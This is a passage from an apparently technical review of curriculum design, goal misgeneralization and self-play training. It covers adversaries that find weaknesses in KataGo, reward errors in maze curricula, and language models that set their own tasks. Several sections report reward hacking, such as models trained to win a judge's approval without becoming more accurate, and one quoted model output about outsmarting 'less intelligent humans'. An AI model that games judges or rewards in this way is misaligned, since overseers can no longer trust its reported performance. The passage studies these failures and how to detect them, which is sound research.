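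Samvelyan describes MADRID, a method that requires designers to choose which differences between situations matter. It searches for weaknesses in trained football-playing agents and divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position. For each cell and each reference policy, it keeps the situation with the highest regret found so far, so a severe weakness in one cell cannot displace weaknesses found in others. For the mouse, the cells could be combinations of cheese and dish positions. This would protect against neglect of the dish only if the designer had thought to include its position.

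Another option is to cover many levels before concentrating on any. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in a network from easy to hard. The method first follows random paths through the network, and only later sends more paths out from levels with high estimated regret. Liu and Chen argue that regret is a poor guide early on because it is high almost everywhere, and because many paths from a few starting points pass through many of the same levels.

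### Adversarial training in Go

In the board game Go, for example, defences have worked against some attacks but failed against closely related ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. Other researchers had already trained an adversary that loses to amateurs but beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary uses a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones, misjudges how safe the ring is, and loses it.

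Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

- *Practice positions.* KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its practice games from hand-written positions that resembled the attack. The fraction was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- *Repeated rounds.* The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary.
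- *A different network.* They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses, in case the network design caused the weakness.

The first defence stopped the original attack completely. In the second, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, when it searched 256 positions per move. The third did not remove the weakness, and even the original adversary, without any retraining, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move. New adversaries did much better against all three:

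| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
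| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Repeated rounds | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attack on the second defence almost stopped working when KataGo searched more positions, while the original attack on the undefended program had kept working. But training that separate attack took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

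In the repeated rounds, each improved KataGo could still beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, so the failure was not cycling. All the adversaries attacked a ring of stones, but they varied its size, its location and the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the versions it faced but did not reliably learn a general defense.

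These results show patchy robustness, not a changed goal. KataGo loses because it lacks the skill to judge some positions correctly, and nothing suggests that it had stopped playing to win. The attacker also plays against KataGo rather than designing levels for it. Curriculum designers should still train a fresh adversary against the finished agent, because a low success rate for the adversary used in training shows little about how a new one would do. Results for some of the mice trained with restricted cheese positions suggest that goals may generalise better than these defences did.

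### When hard cases change the odds

Oversampling can also mislead an agent when some facts about a level are hidden from it at the time it has to act. Its best action then depends on how common each possibility is. If the curriculum changes those frequencies, it may teach an action that is wrong in deployment. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift.

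Their simplest example ends with the agent choosing between an apple and a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the agent cannot see which. Eating the correct fruit earns 3 if it is the apple and 10 if it is the banana, and eating the wrong one earns nothing. If the apple is correct in a fraction q of levels, always eating the apple earns 3q on average, and always eating the banana earns 10(1 − q).

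| Share of levels where the apple is correct | Always apple | Always banana | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | Banana |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Banana |
| 10/13, about 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Apple |

In deployment the share is 0.7, so the agent should always eat the banana. If the curriculum raises the share to 0.8, the agent learns to eat the apple instead. It then earns 2.1 in deployment instead of 3.0, or 30% less, even though it learned the best behaviour for the levels it trained on.

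A regret-maximising adversary can increase regret by changing the share. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 in levels where the apple is correct and zero in the others, so the adversary supplies apple levels. When the agent switches to apples, its regret in banana levels is 10, so the adversary supplies those instead.

Perfect training would not fully solve this problem. An agent minimises its worst regret by eating the apple with probability 3/13, which gives it a regret of 30/13, or about 2.31, in both kinds of level. In deployment, this policy earns about 2.79, which is 0.21 less than always eating the banana. This loss equals the irreducible regret gap from Theorem 3. Knowing which fruit was correct would raise the average deployment return from 3.0 to 5.1, a gain of 2.1, and the gap is the difference between 2.31 and 2.1.

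The shift does no harm when the agent can infer the relevant fact from its observations, provided that training includes every kind of level found in deployment. A mouse that can see the cheese does not need to guess how often the cheese is in the corner, so an adversary can oversample mazes with the cheese elsewhere without misleading the mouse in this way.

### Correcting the odds

The simplest correction lets the adversary control everything except the hidden fact, which the program draws at its true frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding and tested it with q = 0.7 in the fruit task, where the agent first has to cross up to eight rooms and kick down locked doors. Over ten runs of 200 million steps, domain randomization reached an average return of about 1.0 because the rooms were too hard without a curriculum. Ordinary robust level replay did worse, and the correct fruit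 in its curriculum swung between apple and banana. With naive grounding, the adversary could still increase the number of rooms gradually, and the agent learned to eat the banana whenever it reached the end.

Naive grounding can give an agent too little practice with rare hidden conditions. Suppose black ice is rare and a driving agent cannot see it. A curriculum with many icy roads could make the agent too cautious in ordinary weather, but one with the true amount of ice would provide little practice on it. Jiang and colleagues' method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the adversary choose icy roads but changes what the agent learns from them.

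At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact state and redraws the ice on the road ahead. It uses the probability that a driver who knew the true frequencies would assign after seeing the road so far. The agent then learns from what its action leads to in this second simulator. In their racing task, each track has its own rate of ice, which averages 1 in 16. After N tiles of track, of which k had ice, the expected rate for the remaining tiles is

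(1 + k) / (16 + N)

If five of the first 20 tiles are icy, this is 6/36, or about 17%. The car can therefore practise skidding on an unusually icy track without learning that such tracks are common.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method for 5 million steps and tested them on models of Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
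|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Both corrections beat ordinary level replay under the true distribution, and SAMPLR did best on icier tracks. Ordinary level replay showed the agent less ice than domain randomization did, although the black-ice example might suggest the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher returns, so the agent can fall further short on them, which raises their regret. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on which levels seem difficult.

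According to the blog post *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, SAMPLR assumes that designers can separate the facts that change the best policy from the rest, that they know the true frequencies of those facts, and that they can reset the simulator to any state. The post calls the first two assumptions rarely practical. Its alternative, DRED, starts from a set of realistic levels and trains a generative model to produce similar ones, which keeps the shift small but doesn't remove it. On unusual levels related to the starting set, DRED's agents did two to three times better than agents trained with the next best method.

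### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

An agent that always eats the apple might have learned to pursue apples, or it might be pursuing the reward while acting as if the apple is usually correct. When the agent can't tell which fruit is correct, it behaves the same way in both cases. A designer can distinguish them by telling the agent which fruit is correct.

| Test | Right goal, wrong odds | Goal of eating apples |
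|---|---|---|
| Correct fruit hidden | Eats the apple | Eats the apple |
| Sign shows that the banana is correct | Eats the banana | Eats the apple |
| Banana correct on every try, with results visible | Switches to the banana after some failures | Keeps eating the apple |

The test works only if the agent knows how to use the information, because an agent that has never seen such a sign may ignore it whatever its goal. Training with signs on apples and bananas would teach the agent to use them, but those levels would also penalise a preference for apples and could correct the goal before the test. The designer could instead teach the agent to read signs with other pairs of fruit and save apples and bananas for the test. The third test needs an agent that remembers earlier tries and has learned to adapt to them.

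A similar test could help show why a driver goes slowly in good weather. If the driver has memory and its training led it to expect ice, it should speed up after a long stretch of clear road. If it has learned to drive slowly for its own sake, it should stay slow. Jiang and colleagues measured returns and which fruit the agents ate, but did not run this kind of test.

A misleading cue can make it especially hard to tell whether an agent has a wrong belief or a wrong goal. The blog post on zero-shot transfer describes an agent with a limited field of view looking for the exit of a cave. In real caves, plants grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. An adversary might put lava near the exit because such levels are harder, and so teach the agent to search near lava. In a real cave, the agent would then head competently in the wrong direction, as if lava were its goal. To tell which it is,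 a designer could put the exit in plain view on one side of the agent and lava on the other. The agent should walk to the exit if it was only wrong about where the exit is, and to the lava if it learned the wrong goal.

The fix depends on whether the agent has the wrong goal or a wrong belief. If it has the wrong goal, it needs more levels where the exit and the lava are visibly apart. If it has the right goal but a wrong belief, those levels may change nothing, because it already behaves well in them. It needs levels with hidden exits in realistic places, at realistic frequencies.

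## When the task generator also affects the reward

Adding levels with the exit in plain view, or using more realistic frequencies, helps only if the reward in those levels is right. If the reward is wrong in some levels, an adversary can do more harm than random training, because it tends to find those levels and train the agent on them repeatedly.

### How an adversary finds reward errors

Designers usually check a reward function in ordinary situations, so the remaining mistakes tend to be in unusual ones, where an adversary also searches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels instead of trusting the reward there.

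Suppose an episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, and the mouse should get a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In one maze out of 1,000, a bug gives that reward for the dish instead. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets nothing in that maze, although a reward of 1 was available. Its regret calculated from the faulty reward is therefore 1, although its true regret is zero.

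As the mouse improves, mazes with the bug make up a larger share of those with a recorded regret of 1. The share is about 9% when the mouse fails in 1% of the correctly rewarded mazes, and about 91% when it fails in only 0.01% of them.

Level replay then keeps a buggy maze at the top of its ranking. At the lowest replay temperature in the earlier example, the top maze out of 1,000 gets 87% of the score-based draws, so one buggy maze could dominate training. The maze loses its rank only when the mouse learns to go to the dish in it.

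| Policy | Recorded regret, correct mazes | Recorded regret, buggy mazes | True regret, buggy mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the dish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

How far the mistake spreads depends on whether the mouse can recognise the buggy mazes. If the bug occurs only when the cheese touches a wall, the mouse can learn to go to the dish in those mazes and to the cheese everywhere else. If the buggy mazes look like the others, choosing at random between the dish and the cheese gives the lowest worst-case recorded regret. The mouse would then miss the cheese half the time in every maze, including the 999 out of 1,000 where the reward is correct.

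The bug would have little effect under domain randomization, because going to the cheese earns 0.999 on average and going to the dish earns 0.001. A proxy goal can survive ordinary training when the situations that would correct it are rare, and for the same reason a rare reward error does little damage.

A more accurate regret estimate does not help here, since it uses the same faulty reward. It may even speed up the damage, because an exact calculation detects the buggy maze at once, while a sample-based estimate detects it only after the mouse has reached the dish there by accident.

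This is reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization, because the training reward itself reinforces the wrong behaviour. More training on levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one would correct the proxy, but training longer in the buggy mazes makes the mouse's behaviour worse. Its recorded return in those mazes is high, so designers need another way to check whether it got the cheese.

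An adversary's list of high-regret levels is a good place to start checking for the bug. If the mouse fails in only 0.01% of the correct mazes, a person who inspects 100 mazes with a recorded regret of 1 should find the bug in about 91 of them. A random sample of 100 mazes would probably not include any with the bug.

### Language models that set their own tasks

In a maze simulator, the adversary chooses the maze and separate code computes the reward. When a language model writes the training tasks, the same model may also help determine which answers count as correct.

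Some of these systems closely resemble regret-based environment design. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes training as a minimax game in which one model plays both the challenger that writes instructions and the solver that follows them. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a system called SPADE stores regret scores for past environments and uses them to guide the generation of new ones.

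Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a single model on programming tasks that it writes itself:

1. *Propose.* The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. *Check.* A Python interpreter runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs.
3. *Answer.* In one type of task, the model has to predict the output. In another, it has to find an input that produces a given output. In a third, it has to write a program that fits some examples.
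4. *Reward.* The interpreter checks the answer, and a correct one earns 1. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds.

The proposer's reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, which differs slightly from learnability, which peaks at a 50% success rate. A seven-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. In a related model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the final average only from 46.8 to 45.4, so most of the gain did not depend on learning to choose tasks.

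Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without the interpreter. They start with two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. If a fraction p of the answers match the label, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing problems that resemble others in the same batch. The system then generates 8,000 problems, keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and rewards the Solver for giving the label.

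Suppose the Solver answers "12" six times and "14" four times. The majority answer, 12, becomes the label, and the Challenger earns 0.8 before any penalty. If the correct answer is 14, training rewards the Solver for getting the problem wrong. The Challenger earns the most for problems on which the Solver is evenly split, but a slim majority is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The Challenger's reward therefore pushes the curriculum towards problems with wrong labels, much as recorded regret pushes it towards the buggy mazes.

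### Falling label accuracy and gains that reverse

Huang and colleagues measured this with a four-billion-parameter model. They used Google's Gemini to judge whether the labels were correct and also tested a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
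| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The model scored 42.6 before training, so the fourth round undid only part of the gain. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident when it labels its own problems, which would explain why the one-model version did worse.

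The exact accuracy of the labels is uncertain. A separate analysis with GPT-4o as the judge gave 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds. Either judge may have made mistakes on hard problems, but measured accuracy clearly declined with both.

Wrong labels alone do not explain the reversal. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduced variety or amplified the model's biases. Repetition did matter, since removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

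Other results are mixed. In *VisPlay* (2025), a similar system for questions about images, estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61%, while the model's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports no reversal within five rounds. Its model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five.

### Answers checked by code and answers chosen by vote

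In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a four-billion-parameter model scored 49.9 on mathematics after training with R-Zero, which uses majority votes, and 46.4 after training with Absolute Zero, which uses checked answers. These scores don't show which source of reward works better, because R-Zero trained the model on mathematics problems and Absolute Zero trained it on programming tasks.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. Their model wrote programs and predicted the outputs. In some runs, it earned reward when its prediction matched the real output. In others, each prediction's reward was the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The researchers also trained the model with and without a filter that admitted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a simple artificial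 language where every valid program has exactly one output.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Real output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

The filter mattered more than the reward. Without it, the Python tasks included programs whose output varied from run to run, and even a reward based on real outputs taught the model nothing useful. In the artificial language, where such programs cannot occur, the source of the reward made a clear difference. The agreement reward left the model worse than before training, while the real-output reward left it about the same.

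With the agreement reward and no filter, the model was giving the same wrong answer nearly every time within about 200 training steps, and earning almost the full reward. Ambiguous tasks then received more reward than clean ones because unanimous agreement was easiest to reach on them, so low reward did not limit the effect of bad data.

The filter relied on running the code, so the results with it on do not show that agreement can replace an outside check. Pu and colleagues also let a random fraction of the invalid tasks through. When 5% got through, the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test tasks stayed at about 67%. At 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.4%, but an average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so a designer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

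### What running the code cannot check

Running a program shows what it does, which may differ from what the task asked for. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote tasks in words, along with programs that supplied the answers. In all 1,302 tasks the researchers checked, the program contained the same misreading, so running it confirmed the wrong answer.

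After three rounds of training on these answers, the model read the phrase correctly in at most 3% of its attempts. When a copy of the model from before the misreading wrote the answer programs instead, the figure rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs. That copy was known not to share the error, but designers will rarely have such a model.

Correct answers were not always enough either. The system trained only on tasks that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The researchers had also taught the model to count from zero when asked for the "k-th smallest" number, and it did so almost every time. Nearly all the tasks that could have corrected this had a success rate of zero, so the system discarded them. In one run, six rounds of training reduced the misreading only from 100% to 96%. Similarly, a learnability score filters out mazes that the mouse never solves.

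Even when answers are checked reliably, the task generator can still write useless tasks. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write mathematical statements and another to prove them, with the program Lean checking every proof. The first model was rewarded for statements that were hard but provable. Over time, it shifted to long, convoluted statements, more than 80% of which had conclusions of the form "A or B".

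The researchers then added a third model, the Guide, which scored each statement for clarity and for relevance to a problem the prover had not yet solved. With the Guide, the share of "or" statements stayed close to that in the original problems. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the roughly 3,300 problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each problem.

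### Judges that reward persuasive errors

Many tasks have no exact answer for a program to check, so the reward comes from another model's judgement. The 2024 method eva uses self-play to align language models. Zhao and colleagues say its main bottleneck is its learned reward model, which they consider unreliable for reasoning tasks. In *SCOPE* (2026), a challenger writes tasks about documents and a fixed judge marks the solver's answers. Without quality filters, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to the documents.

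*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the challenger and solver, using pairs of answers that the system labels as better and worse. An independent evaluator agreed with more than 60% of the labels in every round for one kind of pair. For another kind, it agreed with 21% in the first round and fewer than half in each of the first three rounds.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training a model against a judge can raise the judge's reward without making the answers more accurate. A model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to produce answers it would accept. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, the acceptance rate did not become inflated.

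The questions came from a fixed set, so no task generator contributed to this failure. Zhou also prevented the model from writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left more wrong answers for the judge to accept. With written reasoning, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points instead of 74. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%.

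### The quarantine rule

In October 2026, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule to catch this pattern during training. They trained a small model to design web pages in several families of automatically generated tasks, with part of the reward coming from judge models. For each environment, they also track a "canary", a score from human experts or from a judge that plays no part in training. They quarantine an environment for human review if, over a set number of steps,

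slope of the judged reward > 0 and slope of the canary score ≤ 0

For example, if the judged reward rises from 0.60 to 0.72 while the experts' score stays at 0.55, the model may be learning to raise the judge's score without designing better pages. Quarantine stops training in that environment until someone reviews it.

The researchers used the rule but did not compare training with and without it, so their results don't show whether it helped. They report that no quarantine remained unresolved at the end, and that the gap between the gain in reward and the gain in expert ratings was 0.045 on held-out tasks, within their limit of 0.05. But they had also screened each part of the reward in advance for agreement with experts and resistance to gaming, which may account for the small gap.

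The formula does nothing if the judged reward rises by 0.30 and the canary by only 0.01. Even if the canary is truly flat, random variation will give it a slightly positive slope about half the time, so a single check would miss about half of these cases.

The choice of canary matters even more. Zhou found that answers trained to satisfy one judge also fooled others. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama-family judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma-family judge. A canary based on either judge would probably have risen along with the training reward, and the rule would not have triggered. A canary based on the correct answers would have stayed flat and exposed the problem.

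### Accuracy, beliefs and goals

None of these language-model studies tested which goal a model had learned. They measured accuracy, agreement, judges' scores or task quality. A drop in accuracy might come from wrong labels, lost skills or a narrower range of answers, so it is not evidence that a model has started to pursue a different goal.

Zhao and colleagues report what they call an "uh-oh moment", when a model trained with their method wrote about outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". They saw several worrying passages from this model but did not test whether it acted on any such aim.

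Chauhan and colleagues came closest, by testing which rule a model had learned. After correcting the "at most n" misreading, they tested the model on lists that did not contain n, where the old misreading gives the right answer. In the run with the largest correction, the share of answers that counted too many numbers rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds. The model often included the next number above n.

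The training tasks could not rule out this misreading. Of 10,924 tasks about the phrase, only four used a list without n. In the others, "count everything up to n" and "count up to the first number that is n or more" gave the same answer, just as going to the cheese and going to the corner give the same result when the cheese is in the corner. The researchers also found that some of the model's correct training answers rested on faulty reasoning, and they could not tell whether this or the ambiguous tasks mattered more. The model learned a wrong reading of a phrase, but they detected it only because they tested cases where the two rules differ.

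## Testing which goal the trained agent follows

Designers can list the goals the agent might have learned, build levels where each goal would take the agent to a different place, and record where it goes. Chauhan and colleagues tested their model's reading of "at most n" in much the same way.

### Listing the rival goals

Several goals usually fit the training behaviour about equally well. For the CoinRun agent, the blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists "go to the end of the level", with "always travel to the right" as an alternative. Both work in every training level, and they lead to different behaviour only if, for example, the agent does not start at the left edge. For Shah and colleagues' monster world, the post gives three goals that might do similarly well in training: collect shields and apples, collect shields only while monsters exist, or collect exactly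 five shields and then apples. The agent's behaviour in long episodes looked most like the first. The post suggests that training favours simple goals because they constrain fewer of the network's parameters, but it reports no experiment.

The agent's training history can help rank the list. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the objects it learned to pursue. In a simplified version, an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. All values start at zero, and training on an object raises its colour and shape values equally until they add up to 4.

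| Training so far | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After both rounds, a black cross is worth 2 and a black plus 1, so the agent would prefer crosses, even though it most recently earned its reward for reaching a plus. The full model also lets the agent learn some features faster than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the rounds did nearly as well. Nobody has tried the model on a curriculum that keeps changing.

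### Building levels that separate the rivals

Designers need held-out levels that separate each rival goal from the true goal and the rivals from each other. If the rivals are the corner and the dish, they can use the dish mazes and corner mazes from the cycling example. Mazes with the cheese, the corner and the dish all in different places then show which one the mouse prefers. Designers should leave out mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese or where the shortest path to it runs through the corner or the dish.

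The test mazes should also be no harder than the ordinary ones. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) mirrored, rotated and transposed grid worlds, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. Their agent, a language model that had to reach a goal square, did about equally well on the changed grids. A designer could likewise mirror the mouse's maze to move the cheese from the top-left corner to the top-right, so that if the mouse failed, the maze's difficulty would not be the reason.

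Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless object would attract their agent. When they removed a locked door but left its key in the grid, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a key on it, and the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. Both routes give the same return, so this test can show an attraction that regret would not measure. The agent reached the goal in 71% of attempts with the key present and 76% without it, but with about 100 attempts of each kind, this difference could be due to chance.

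### Records and controls

During training, designers should log a separate distinguishing share for each rival, so that they notice if the curriculum neglects one.

They should also save checkpoints, since the apparent goal can depend on when training stops. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In the run they describe in most detail, 60% of the levels had the cheese in a random place. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. Each stage was stable for a long time, and the changes between stages were fairly abrupt. A designer who stopped training in the middle stage would have had a mouse with the wrong goal,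 even though most of its training levels favoured going to the cheese over going to the corner.

Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a theory of an idealised learner that trades regret against complexity. Their measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, is low when many nearby settings of the network's parameters work equally well. The learner switches from a simple policy to a more complex one after about n attempts, where

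n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

The estimated complexity averaged about 126 in the corner stage and 329 in the cheese stage, a difference of about 200. If the corner policy's average regret were 0.1 higher, the switch would come after about 20,000 attempts. If distinguishing levels were ten times rarer, the difference in regret would be about 0.01, and the switch would come after about 250,000 attempts. These regret values are invented, and Elliott and colleagues say the link between their theory and gradient training is still an open question.

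To find out what the adversary contributed, designers need a control group of agents trained by domain randomization on the same base levels for the same number of training steps. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, scoring levels roughly tripled the number of simulated steps, so a second control group with three times as many training steps would make the comparison fairer.

Each method also needs several random seeds. If eight runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. With 30 successful runs, that limit falls to about 10%.

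### Reading the results

It helps to record whether the agent reaches the true goal first, the rival goal first, or neither before time runs out, as Brown and Young did for pairs of objects. The last outcome distinguishes a lost mouse from one that deliberately went somewhere else.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low true return, high proxy return | Wrong goal | Repeat in mirrored mazes of equal difficulty |
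| Low true return, low proxy return | Incompetence, or an unlisted goal | Test on ordinary levels and look at where the agent ends up |
| High true return, high proxy return | The agent visits both places, or the levels do not separate the goals | See which place it reaches first |
| Success on one rival's levels, failure on another's | Focusing | Compare the two distinguishing shares |
| Alternation between rivals across checkpoints | Cycling | Look at each run separately, with closer checkpoints |
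| Mixed results on one kind of level | A goal that depends on the situation | Sort the levels by distance and layout |

A mixed result can follow a predictable pattern. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes, the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. Using three measures of distance, the researchers correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82% of cases, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for path length.

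When the agent cannot see a relevant fact, designers should rule out a wrong belief before concluding that its goal is wrong. A low true return also does not show that the agent does harm. To assess harm, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares that return with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent.

### A worked audit

The figures in this audit are invented to illustrate three kinds of failure, not to rank the methods. The designers want the mouse to reach the cheese, and they list reaching the corner and reaching the dish as rival goals. The base generator puts the cheese on the dish in the corner in 98% of mazes, on the dish outside the corner in 1%, and in the corner with the dish elsewhere in 1%. Training episodes end when the mouse reaches the cheese or the dish. Both adversaries estimate regret from samples.

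The designers train eight mice with each method for 200 million steps. They then test each mouse on 256 solvable mazes of each kind and record which place it reaches first.

| | Domain randomization | Level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of training levels* | | | |
| Cheese outside the corner | 1% | 62% | 46% |
| Cheese off the dish | 1% | 0.2% | 44% |
| *Cheese on the dish, in the corner* | | | |
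| Reaches the cheese | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| *Cheese on the dish, outside the corner* | | | |
| Cheese / corner / neither | 5 / 92 / 3% | 95 / 2 / 3% | 50 / 47 / 3% |
| *Cheese in the corner, dish elsewhere* | | | |
| Cheese / dish / neither | 96 / 1 / 3% | 6 / 91 / 3% | 51 / 46 / 3% |
| *All three apart* | | | |
| Cheese / corner / dish / neither | 4 / 91 / 2 / 3% | 5 / 2 / 90 / 3% | 4 / 47 / 46 / 3% |

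**The mice trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal, which is to reach the corner.** They find their way well but ignore the cheese when it is elsewhere. A second control, trained for 600 million steps, still reaches the cheese first in only 9% of the mazes with the cheese and dish outside the corner, so longer training is not a practical fix. The designers should next change the generator so that the cheese is outside the corner in 10% of mazes, which was about enough in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner world, and then repeat the dish tests. The mice passed those tests only because the cheese was in the corner, and they might switch to the dish once the corner no longer reliably brings reward.

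With level replay, the adversary corrected the mice's habit of running to the corner, and the control shows that the base levels alone would not have done so. But the mice learned to go to the dish, and the share of levels that could have corrected this fell from 1% to 0.2%. The designers use a shortest-path program to calculate exact regret in 40 mazes with the cheese off the dish. It averages 0.9, while the adversary's estimate averages 0.05. The estimate is low because each episode ends when the mouse reaches the dish, so the mouse never goes on to find the cheese. The next step is to give the adversary exact regret and train again.

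**ACCEL: cycling.** On average, these mice look half-trained. But they almost never end up at neither place, and the separate runs all have scores near 5% or 95%. Four of the eight mice run to the corner and four go to the dish. The checkpoints of one run explain why:

| Training steps | 50 million | 100 million | 150 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches cheese on the dish, outside the corner | 5% | 94% | 6% | 95% |
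| Reaches cheese in the corner, dish elsewhere | 96% | 7% | 95% | 6% |
| Apparent goal | Corner | Dish | Corner | Dish |

The two distinguishing shares rise and fall with these changes, so their averages of 46% and 44% are misleading. The next step is to reserve part of the buffer for each kind of maze and to add mazes where all three places are separate, which penalise both rival goals at once.

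Each retrained mouse needs new test mazes. If the designers used a set of mazes to choose a fix, good results on that set may show only that the fix suits those mazes.

### What behaviour cannot settle

A mouse that passed every test in this audit might still follow a goal that nobody listed. For example, it might go to the only object that is not a wall or a dish, in which case it would also go to a piece of soap. Brown and Young's method reduces this risk somewhat, because they tested every pair among 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had met in training, but it covers only the features that the designers chose to vary.

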